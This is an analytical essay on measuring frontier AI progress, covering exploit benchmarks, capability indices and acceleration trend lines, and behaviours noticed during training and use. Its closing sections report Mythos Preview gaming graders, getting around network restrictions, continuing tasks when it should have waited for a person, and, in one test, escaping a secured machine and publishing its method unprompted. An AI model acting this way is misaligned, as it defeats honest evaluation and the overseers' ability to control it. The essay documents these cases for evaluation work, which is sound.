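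Cybench, a set of security puzzles, was also too easy to measure further improvement. Anthropic ran 35 of the puzzles ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved them every time. Epoch AI found that nearly saturated tests had helped hide Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in developing exploits.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was hard enough to measure it. By late May they had results from two new academic tests and an updated one of their own:

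- ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and awards credit for 16 separate steps toward a full exploit. Mythos Preview achieved full control with 21 flaws. No other model managed this with the same scaffold, though one did so with two flaws using a private scaffold.
- ExploitGym had 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. With two hours per task and some defenses switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. If any flaw counts, the figures are 226 and 36.
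- SCONE-bench tests attacks on smart contracts, programs that manage money on a blockchain. The updated version has 12 cases, all reported after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next model.

These results support Anthropic's April claim because the gap also appeared on tests that Anthropic had not chosen for the announcement. They are not fully independent, since Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's developers checked the results and transcripts. The ratio between the models varies from about 10 to 1 on ExploitGym's intended flaws to 6 to 1 when any flaw counts. SCONE-bench provides the weakest evidence of the three because its dollar total comes from only 12 contracts.

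### Unknown flaws and secret details

Tests on known flaws can be contaminated by published solutions. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. This was one of their main reasons for turning to flaws that nobody had reported.

Unknown flaws are good evidence of what Mythos Preview can do, since the model can't have memorized them, but weaker evidence of how far it surpassed Opus 4.6. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so there is no maximum score. The number a model finds also depends on how long it searches. Carlini and colleagues ran the scaffold a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for just under $20,000, and found several dozen problems besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would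 find it. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance per run of finding a particular flaw, a hundred runs will miss it about 90% of the time. An older model given only a hundred runs could therefore look incapable even if it were just as good.

Opus 4.6 was also a reasonably strong baseline for this work. Carlini and colleagues write that it found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and that all 112 bugs they found with it and reported to Firefox were real. A fair comparison would run both models on the same code, with the same budget, before anyone published the flaws. The OSS-Fuzz comparison came close, because it used a fixed set of entry points and the ten programs that Mythos Preview took over completely had patches for all their known flaws.

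Another difficulty is that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched in April, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and offered two substitutes.

Carlini and colleagues had security contractors review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if these results held for the remaining reports, those would include over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic sends the most severe reports to human reviewers first, so the sample may not represent the rest. If it were random, the margin of error on the 89% would be about four percentage points. The evidence would also be stronger if the reviewers had rated each flaw before seeing the model's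 rating.

The other substitute was the set of 15 cryptographic hashes, each computed from a file that describes or demonstrates a flaw. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash or produce a different file with the same hash. Anthropic promised to release each file once disclosure of the flaw was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

Until the files are released, the hashes prove very little. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files could be empty. Even after release, a matching hash shows that Anthropic had the exploit on a certain date, but not how much help the model had. The hashes and the contractors' review make it more credible that the findings are real and serious, but neither shows whether Opus 4.6 would have found the same flaws, and a claim about a jump in capability depends on that too.

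### From one card to the next

By September, much of the April test set had changed. Anthropic released its next model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters but looser safeguards, for vetted users.

| Test | April, Mythos Preview | September, Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox 147 | 181 working exploits | 245 out of 250 |
| OSS-Fuzz | About 7,000 entry points | About 830 entry points |
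| CyberGym | 83% | Dropped as saturated |
| Cybench | 100% | Left out |
| AI research suite | Reported for comparison only | Not run |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Not yet available | Added |

The tests were dropped in stages. The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 still included CyberGym. The July card for Claude Opus 5 included ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, and added ExploitGym.

The Firefox 147 test has the longest record of results. Mythos 5 produced 221 exploits and Opus 5 produced 131. The latest score of 245 out of 250 nearly saturates the test. The test may also be contaminated, because Firefox 148 had fixed the flaws before April and Mythos 5.1's training data, which runs to June 2026, could include information about the fixes. Mythos Preview had less opportunity to learn from the fixes.

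The OSS-Fuzz results for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 are not directly comparable because Anthropic changed the test. It narrowed the set to entry points with known crashing inputs, where a model is much more likely to find something. Mythos 5.1 took complete control of 17 targets out of about 830 entry points, compared with ten out of 7,000 for Mythos Preview, a success rate about fourteen times as high. It caused at least a basic crash in 79% of trials, compared with about 9% for Mythos Preview. It is more useful to compare Mythos 5.1 with other models on the new set. Mythos 5.1 reached complete control 17 times, Mythos 5 13 times and Opus 5 four times, though all three found crashes at nearly the same rate.

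The ExploitBench results may understate the improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 because the two models were scored differently. Mythos Preview achieved full control with 21 of 41 flaws (51%), counting any flaw it exploited at least once in six attempts. Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410 individual attempts (54%). Mythos Preview's success rate per attempt could have been as low as 9%.

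Readers also need to know which form of a model Anthropic tested. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1 about as capable as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and reports capability scores only for Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. Someone who tested Fable 5.1 through the public service could wrongly conclude that the new model had lost its predecessor's skills.

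Anthropic replaced the AI research suite with CoBench, an internal test in which a model diagnoses real engineering problems from old copies of the company's code, logs and messages. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so CoBench can help rule out that capability, which the old suite could no longer do. But a new model can score lower without being less capable. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic says the lower score may be because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations.

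Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in its system card. If those tests include Firefox 147, the gain over Opus 5 would be more than 110 exploits, but the gain over Mythos 5.1 could be no more than five. Opus 5 is the natural comparison for a customer because it is the previous model in the same product line. The most capable earlier model is the right comparison for someone asking whether a new danger has appeared.

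OpenAI had less room to show progress with GPT-6.2 because GPT-6 Astra had already saturated ExploitBench and, with OpenAI's scaffold, ARC-AGI-3, and had scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. A successor could add almost nothing to these scores, which is why the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup was still useful in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasizes better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. That kind of improvement can matter even if a saturated score doesn't change, because using fewer tokens per attempt lets a user or an attacker make more attempts.

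### Conditions for a fair comparison

The developer should rerun the older model instead of copying its score from an old card. Anthropic found that a bug had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text in its AI research suite, even when they could handle a million, so it reran Opus 4.6 and updated the results. It also found that its grading of Cybench had marked some correct answers wrong. Reruns should use the same tasks, and if the scaffold has changed, the card should give scores for both models on both the old and new scaffolds.

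Developers need to give both models the same budget of time and tokens, and preferably test them at more than one budget. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours, but fell behind when each had six. A card that reported only the two-hour results would have missed most of the difference. If the score is the best of several attempts, both models also need the same number of attempts.

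The grader should also stay the same. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the model under test judges whether its own ExploitGym attempts used the intended flaw. A stronger model may be a better judge or a more lenient one, and either would affect the gap. Developers should also check for cheating. In the April research suite, Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen there before. It moved work outside the timed part of the program, and it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these trials, but a less careful check could have counted them as progress.

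At least some tasks should be newer than both models' training data and hard enough that neither model scores near the maximum. Developers should report whether safeguards were on and whether they had tried to hold a skill back. Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, so a low score for that model is weaker evidence of what general progress would have produced. Mowshowitz writes that Opus 5 was weaker at cyberattacks partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Opus 5 still produced 131 Firefox exploits, which is some evidence that much of the skill comes with general ability, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview.

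A card should include more than one older model, because a single predecessor may be unusually weak at a task. On the kernel task with the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, which had reached a 252-fold speedup. Mythos Preview's speedup was 2.1 times that of Opus 4.6 but 1.6 times that of Opus 4.5.

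## Trend lines across many generations of models

Even a fair comparison between two models doesn't show how large a gap to expect. Developers release models at irregular intervals, and nearly every model beats its predecessor. If a company's models gain about 14 points a year on some scale, a seven-point gain is ordinary after six months but remarkable after one month. To show that a model departs from the trend, a developer has to score many past models on the same scale, fit a line to their scores, and compare the new model's distance from that line with the uncertainty in its score.

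Few tests last long enough to provide such a scale. The newsletter Understanding AI reports MMLU exam scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Someone who followed only MMLU would think progress had nearly stopped after GPT-4.

### Putting different tests on one scale

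Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b, both on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a steepness, a_b. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the steepness is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27% and a model one unit above it scores 73%. If the steepness is 3, the scores are 5% and 95%. The tasks in a steep benchmark are all about equally hard, so models go quickly from failing most of them to passing most.

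An invented example shows how the formula compares models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a steepness of 1, and X's difficulty is set at 0. Model P scored 88% on X and 27% on Y. The first score puts P's capability two units above X's difficulty, and the second puts it one unit below Y's, so Y has a difficulty of 3. Model Q was tested only on X and scored 50%, so its capability is 0. Model R was tested only on Y and scored 73%, so its capability is 4. R is therefore four units ahead of Q, although its score is only 23 percentage points higher.

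With real data, nobody knows the steepness in advance and the scores don't fit exactly, so the method needs many overlaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores, then found the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that minimized the squared prediction errors. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so for the public index Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

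The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute. Yet when Ho and colleagues plotted the best models by date, capability rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also estimated that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, though the range is wide (0.1 to 0.5).

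### Looking for a bend

Ho and colleagues tested for acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which they placed where the lines best fit the data. They then divided the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means steady progress and a ratio of 2 means progress has doubled in speed. On the real data, the best breakpoint was in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below their chosen threshold of 2. Epoch AI likewise reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

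Ho and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if all models had accelerated. But when they generated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time in some conditions. They recommend the method as a way to flag cases for further investigation.

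A false alarm rate of 38% makes a detection fairly weak evidence that progress has accelerated. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance of an acceleration, and the method never misses a real one, a positive result should raise their estimate to only about 40%.

### Anthropic's version in the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic introduced its own index, the AECI, in the Mythos Preview card. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have results on both the internal and external benchmarks, so the two sets of data are only weakly linked, and AECI scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores.

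For the trend, Anthropic uses each model's best configuration and ignores models that didn't advance its own frontier, which leaves few points. It then computes the slope ratio with each of the three models before the newest one as the breakpoint. The ratios range from 1.86 to 4.3.

An invented example shows why the range is so wide. A company releases a frontier model every six months, and the first five score 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The sixth, in month 30, scores 131 instead of the 125 expected from the trend. Each rate in the table is the rise from the first to the last model in the segment, divided by the time between them. The last column adds a seventh model that scores 136 in month 36.

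| Breakpoint | Earlier rate per year | Later rate per year | Slope ratio | Ratio with the seventh model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 12 | 10 | 14 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Month 18 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Month 24 | 10 | 22 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The sixth model is six points above the trend in every row. A later breakpoint gives a higher ratio because the later segment contains less ordinary progress to dilute the jump. The ratio also depends on the release date. If the sixth model had come out three months earlier and scored 128.5, it would still have been six points above the trend, but the ratio in the bottom row would have been 3.4.

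The seventh model gains the usual five points, so the company's pace has returned to normal. The ratio stays above 1 anyway, because either a single jump or a lasting increase in speed can raise it. Anthropic acknowledged in April that it didn't know whether the new slope would continue.

A new model's distance from the earlier trend line is easier to interpret. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, which is within the error.

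Anthropic checked the April result in two ways. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio held up, and it refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it is new. The second check is useful because a developer may tend to test a new model on whatever it does well, and later benchmarks may correct that bias. Anthropic published no figures from this check. It described the ratio as relatively stable when models and benchmarks were removed, but concluded a few pages later that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with such changes. Readers would need the individual ratios to judge how stable the result is.

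Outsiders have little data to work with. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting read the scores off a plot because Anthropic gave no table. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the public index. These estimates and Anthropic's result may both be right, because the two indices use different benchmarks and cover different models. Anthropic's trend line covers only its own models, while the public one covers the best models from any company, so a company that is catching up with its rivals can steepen its own trend without changing the public one.

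### Too few hard benchmarks

Anthropic reported that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain. According to the formula, on a benchmark with a steepness of 1, models half a unit above and half a unit below the difficulty score 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points. Models four and five units above the difficulty are also one unit apart, but they score 98.2% and 99.3%, a gap of just over a point.

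A few flawed questions or a lucky run can easily move a score by one point. That changes the estimated capability by 0.04 units in the middle of the curve and by nearly a whole unit near the top. Adding many easy benchmarks therefore doesn't give a developer a much better estimate of its strongest model.

Anthropic's error bars come from 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much a score depends on which existing benchmarks the index includes, but not what would happen if someone built harder ones. Anthropic called the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview's strengths more or less apparent.

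### Whether AI caused the bend

Anthropic began publishing the index because its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for automated research. In April, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. The speedup counts only if it comes from AI doing the research, because the danger is a feedback loop in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Extra staff or chips can raise the pace without creating that loop.

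The AECI can therefore help rule out a large speedup from AI, because if general capabilities aren't improving any faster, AI is probably not accelerating the research much. In April the trend line did bend upward, so Anthropic had to argue in the card that AI was not the cause, and gave four reasons.

First, Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to human researchers, who said in interviews that the models of the time hadn't helped them significantly. It couldn't publish the details, so the only outsiders who can check this reason are a few reviewers who received more information.

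Second, the slope measures how fast Anthropic reached Mythos Preview, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models. Anyone can check this reasoning, but it only rules out Mythos Preview as the cause of the bend. If earlier models had caused it, a feedback loop might already have begun.

The third reason is about productivity. Technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was around 4×. Anthropic argued that research also needs computing power to test ideas, so progress speeds up by much less than individual work. It put the overall speedup below 2× and estimated that reaching 2× would take a productivity uplift about ten times larger.

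As a rough check, we can assume that progress grows as a fixed power of productivity. If it takes a 40× uplift to double the pace, the power is about 0.19, and a 4× uplift speeds up progress by about 1.3×. At a power of 0.5, the same 4× uplift would double the pace. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on this power, and Anthropic didn't publish how it made the estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questions what the staff meant by "productivity", since someone can write code four times as fast without being four times as useful. METR later suspected that the staff had overestimated the uplift, which would help Anthropic's case.

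Fourth, staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution, but when Anthropic followed up, it found the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Outsiders can't check these findings either. Anthropic also acknowledged a selection effect, because it investigated claimed successes but not contributions that nobody had noticed.

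Anthropic based its decision that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly on daily use, in which the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after talking to employees and watching their work. The card includes a few examples of failures. In one, the model made four factual errors while writing a technical tutorial, and the user had to catch them, even after two requests to check the facts.

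A small survey mostly fit this judgment. Of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffold. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) thought an earlier staff survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because of its size and wording.

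### What later models did to the line

If Mythos Preview had been the start of a feedback loop, the next models should have moved further and further above the old line. Anthropic has published these scores since then:

| Card | Model | AECI | 95% interval | n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | Mythos Preview (best snapshot) | 158.91 | 156.19 to 162.84 | – |
| June | Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 157.32 to 165.39 | 67 |
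| July | Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |
| September | Mythos 5 (refitted) | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |
| September | Opus 5 (refitted) | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |

The last column is apparently the number of benchmarks used for each score. Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so old scores change. Mythos 5's score fell 1.8 points between June and September, which is more than the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in either card, so the order of models this close together means very little.

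In the June card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been, and that progress had therefore not accelerated further. The gain of 2.4 points in about two months is almost exactly what the old slope predicts, while a doubled slope would predict about 4.5 points. Because the interval around Mythos 5's score extends four points in each direction, the result is consistent with steady progress but can hardly rule out a doubling. The errors may partly cancel when both models take the same tests, but Anthropic gave no interval for the difference between their scores.

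Opus 5 was the first model in its product line to score above the old trend. Its score was nominally the highest so far, but Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model when computing the slope ratios and described the picture as "not conclusive". In September, Anthropic called Opus 5 its previous frontier. Because the trend line has so few points, developers should decide beforehand which models count.

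By September the evidence for steady progress was better. If the pace had doubled since April, scores would have risen by about 11 points, to near 170. The newest model, Mythos 5.1, scored 162, and the top of its interval was 169. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's jump had been a "one-time event" that moved the whole line up. The invented seventh model follows the same pattern, with a normal gain after a single step. However, a shortage of hard benchmarks could also make strong models look closer together than they are.

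The published trend line may also have left out Anthropic's best model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August risk report described an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic had no plan to release it. A feedback loop would show up first in models like this one, but a trend line in system cards won't include them unless the developer adds them.

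Anthropic's confidence was falling even while the index looked steady. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the September card, it mentioned early signs of possible acceleration. It kept many of its leading indicators secret and warned that they lag, so a very recent change would be hard to see.

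On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock offering that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy applies if the company observes such a speedup or expects one. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR, which had seen internal data, had estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed.

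The AECI could not have produced this decision, since it only measures existing models. Anthropic had made the same point in April, when it argued that the measurement is backward-looking while the threshold is forward-looking. At the time, this was a reason to think that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic judged the threshold crossed based on its expectations, without a second bend in the index. The change is reasonable for a safety policy, because waiting for a visible bend could mean acting months late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a fitted line. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that month's card, Mowshowitz (2026) was scathing about this part and headed his section on it "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

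To give outsiders more information, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first measurement tracks the suspected cause directly, which no capability index does.

### OpenAI's index and its High rating

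OpenAI has its own index, the OECI. Readers can't directly compare OECI and AECI scores, because each index's scores depend on the models and benchmarks used to build it. The shapes of the companies' trend lines are more comparable, though each company still chooses its own tests.

In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI rated its models High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds in different places, so this rating doesn't mean that OpenAI's models had gone further than Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could do that without doubling overall progress.

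OpenAI's Critical level is closer to the danger Anthropic describes. A model reaches it if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An index could help show whether a model meets the second condition, since a fivefold speedup would stand out from the noise far better than a doubling. It would be much less useful for deciding on a High rating, which depends on how much the model helps each researcher.

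### Training loss as a second trend line

Pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, provides a trend line without the need to collect benchmarks. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies set common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

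Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself. The main problem is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which now teaches models much of what they can do in science and programming. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
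| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, which is more than a year of progress on Anthropic's old trend. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also objects that a company could change its loss figure by altering how it trains or tests a model, and that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

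These weaknesses make loss more useful alongside the AECI. If a new model is far above the capability trend but its loss follows the trend of earlier models, the jump probably came from later training. If its loss also departs from the trend, pre-training probably improved too. A developer could report this comparison without revealing its methods, which would give readers some evidence for a claim about where a capability came from. Each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared across companies.

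### What a single number hides

The formula gives each model a single capability value for all tasks, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering test and worse than predicted on a test of identifying locations from images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a similar pattern across several generations, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. A model's score therefore depends on how many benchmarks the index includes from each field. Splitting one benchmark into two halves roughly doubles its weight.

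A large gain in a single field can barely move the index. If a model gains 40 points on each of three benchmarks out of a hundred and nothing on the others, its average rises by only 1.2 points. The index isn't a simple average, but the many unchanged scores limit its rise in much the same way. Anthropic's cyber results are an example. The table's score for Mythos Preview is the one R&D World takes from the Opus 4.8 card, so it differs slightly from the June figure.

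| Model | AECI | Firefox 147 exploits (of 250) | ExploitBench full exploits (of 410) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 22 | 2 |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 181 | – |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 221 | 132 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 131 | 99 |

Mythos Preview scores 2.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the index, or about two and a half months of progress on the old trend, but it produced eight times as many Firefox exploits. Anthropic computed the Opus 4.8 score from only 11 benchmarks, so the true gap could be somewhat larger. Even so, a reader could not tell from the index alone that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release and Opus 4.8 was not.

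The bottom two rows also complicate Anthropic's account of where exploit skills come from. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are level on general capability, yet Mythos 5 produced 69% more Firefox exploits. If exploit skill simply followed from general capability, the two should have been much closer. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so general improvement may well explain most of that model's skill, but something else must explain the gap. The AECI also covers many abilities besides the coding, reasoning and autonomy that Anthropic credited in April, so two models with equal scores can still differ in those three.

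The same problem affects claims about acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that the speedup since 2024 may be limited to tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Benchmarks also tend to cover these kinds of tasks, because a computer can check the answers. An index built from benchmarks could rise quickly while models improve slowly at choosing research questions, a skill that would have to improve for AI to take over AI research.

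A developer could publish a separate trend line for each field that matters to its safety decisions. Epoch AI already calculates indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills. But a trend line for exploits would have been hard to draw in April 2026, because the tests that could still separate the strongest models were so new that few older models had scores on them.

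## Capabilities noticed during training, internal use and deployment

Benchmarks and trend lines only cover skills that someone has thought to test. Developers also discover capabilities by accident, for example when a tester hears something odd or a researcher reads through training records. A single case shows that a behavior can occur. To know how often it occurs, readers also need to know how many times it could have occurred, which developers often don't report.

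### A copied voice and a drift into spirituality

OpenAI's GPT-4o, launched in 2024, could listen to speech and answer aloud. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported "rare instances" during testing in which the model unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI already knew that such systems could copy a voice from a short clip and had described similar risks for an earlier speech tool. The surprise was therefore the model's propensity to use a known capability without being asked.

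OpenAI reports the imitation in one sentence, without saying how often it happened or who first heard it. One of the more than 100 outside testers, whose instructions included "exploratory capability discovery", may have heard it first. OpenAI then trained the model on examples in approved voices and built a classifier that cuts off the audio if the voice doesn't match. In internal tests on OpenAI's samples, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct.

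In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the welfare section of its Claude Opus 4 system card that when two copies of the model talked freely, their conversations drifted toward consciousness and then toward spiritual or mystical themes. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of this as an "unexpected attractor state" that "emerged without intentional training". An attractor state is one that conversations tend toward from many different starting points. The behavior was emergent both as a surprise and as a side effect of training. But it was a propensity rather than a new capability, because a model that writes fluently can also write mystical prose on request.

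Anthropic's Sam Bowman told Asterisk magazine in *Claude Finds God* that he first ran into the behavior in the company's experiments. He and a colleague had already seen traces of it online without knowing what the transcripts were, so users had probably noticed it first.

For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic measured how common the "spiritual bliss" pattern was by running 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. The pattern appeared in 32% of the conversations between copies of Opus 4.1. It did not appear from the 4.5 generation onward, though with 200 conversations per model, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Instead, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation. A propensity can evidently disappear within a generation or two, so an old card is a poor guide to a newer model's behavior.

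### New ways of cheating

Through routine checks, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had cheated on the AI research tasks in two new ways. It did the work outside the timed part of a program, and it trained on the grader's data. Anthropic's software searches every transcript from these tests for cheating, refusals and technical faults, and people review each top-scoring run. These checks are a better basis for calling a behavior new than one employee's memory. Still, Anthropic only claims that the cheats were new to these tests, so an earlier model may have used them elsewhere.

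To cheat in these ways, the model had to work out how the tests measured success, which neither task was meant to measure. Yet Mythos Preview cheated less often than earlier Claude models in separate tests designed to tempt models into cheating, including coding problems with no honest solution. Readers need both the rate of cheating and a description of the cases, because a model can cheat less often but more inventively.

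### What each internal channel picks up

Early on, a developer has more records of a model's behavior from training than from any other source. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts for Mythos Preview, had Claude Opus 4.6 summarize them and rate how surprising or worrying each summary was, and gave the results to researchers. The most notable finding was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it skip the assigned work. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

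These figures are shares of a known total, unlike the report of the copied voice. But an older model, Opus 4.6, does the first reading. If Mythos Preview does something that Opus 4.6 doesn't understand, the summary may leave it out, and then no person will look at it. Anthropic also couldn't tell from the training records how the behavior would carry over to real use.

The 24-hour review before internal release was meant to answer that. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, which included replaying a week of real requests from employees' coding sessions. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, but they missed the most worrying behaviors. Anthropic later gave three reasons:

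- The automated tester could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviors were rare.
- Restricting access to a few people also restricted the variety of situations.
- The deadline drew attention to the most blatant failures.

Later monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and this rarity alone could largely explain why they weren't noticed earlier. Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000, and they would still have to recognize it.

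Wider internal use provides a larger sample, but employees mostly report what gets in their way. In reports on the final version of Mythos Preview, the clearest theme was that the model kept working at a task when it should have stopped and waited for a person. Employees are less likely to report a new ability that helps them finish early. Automated monitoring covers far more sessions, but it is best at finding the kinds of problems its designers anticipated.

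In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out through an unexpected email. The escape showed a capability, because the model had been told to attempt it. The model also posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked, which showed a propensity.

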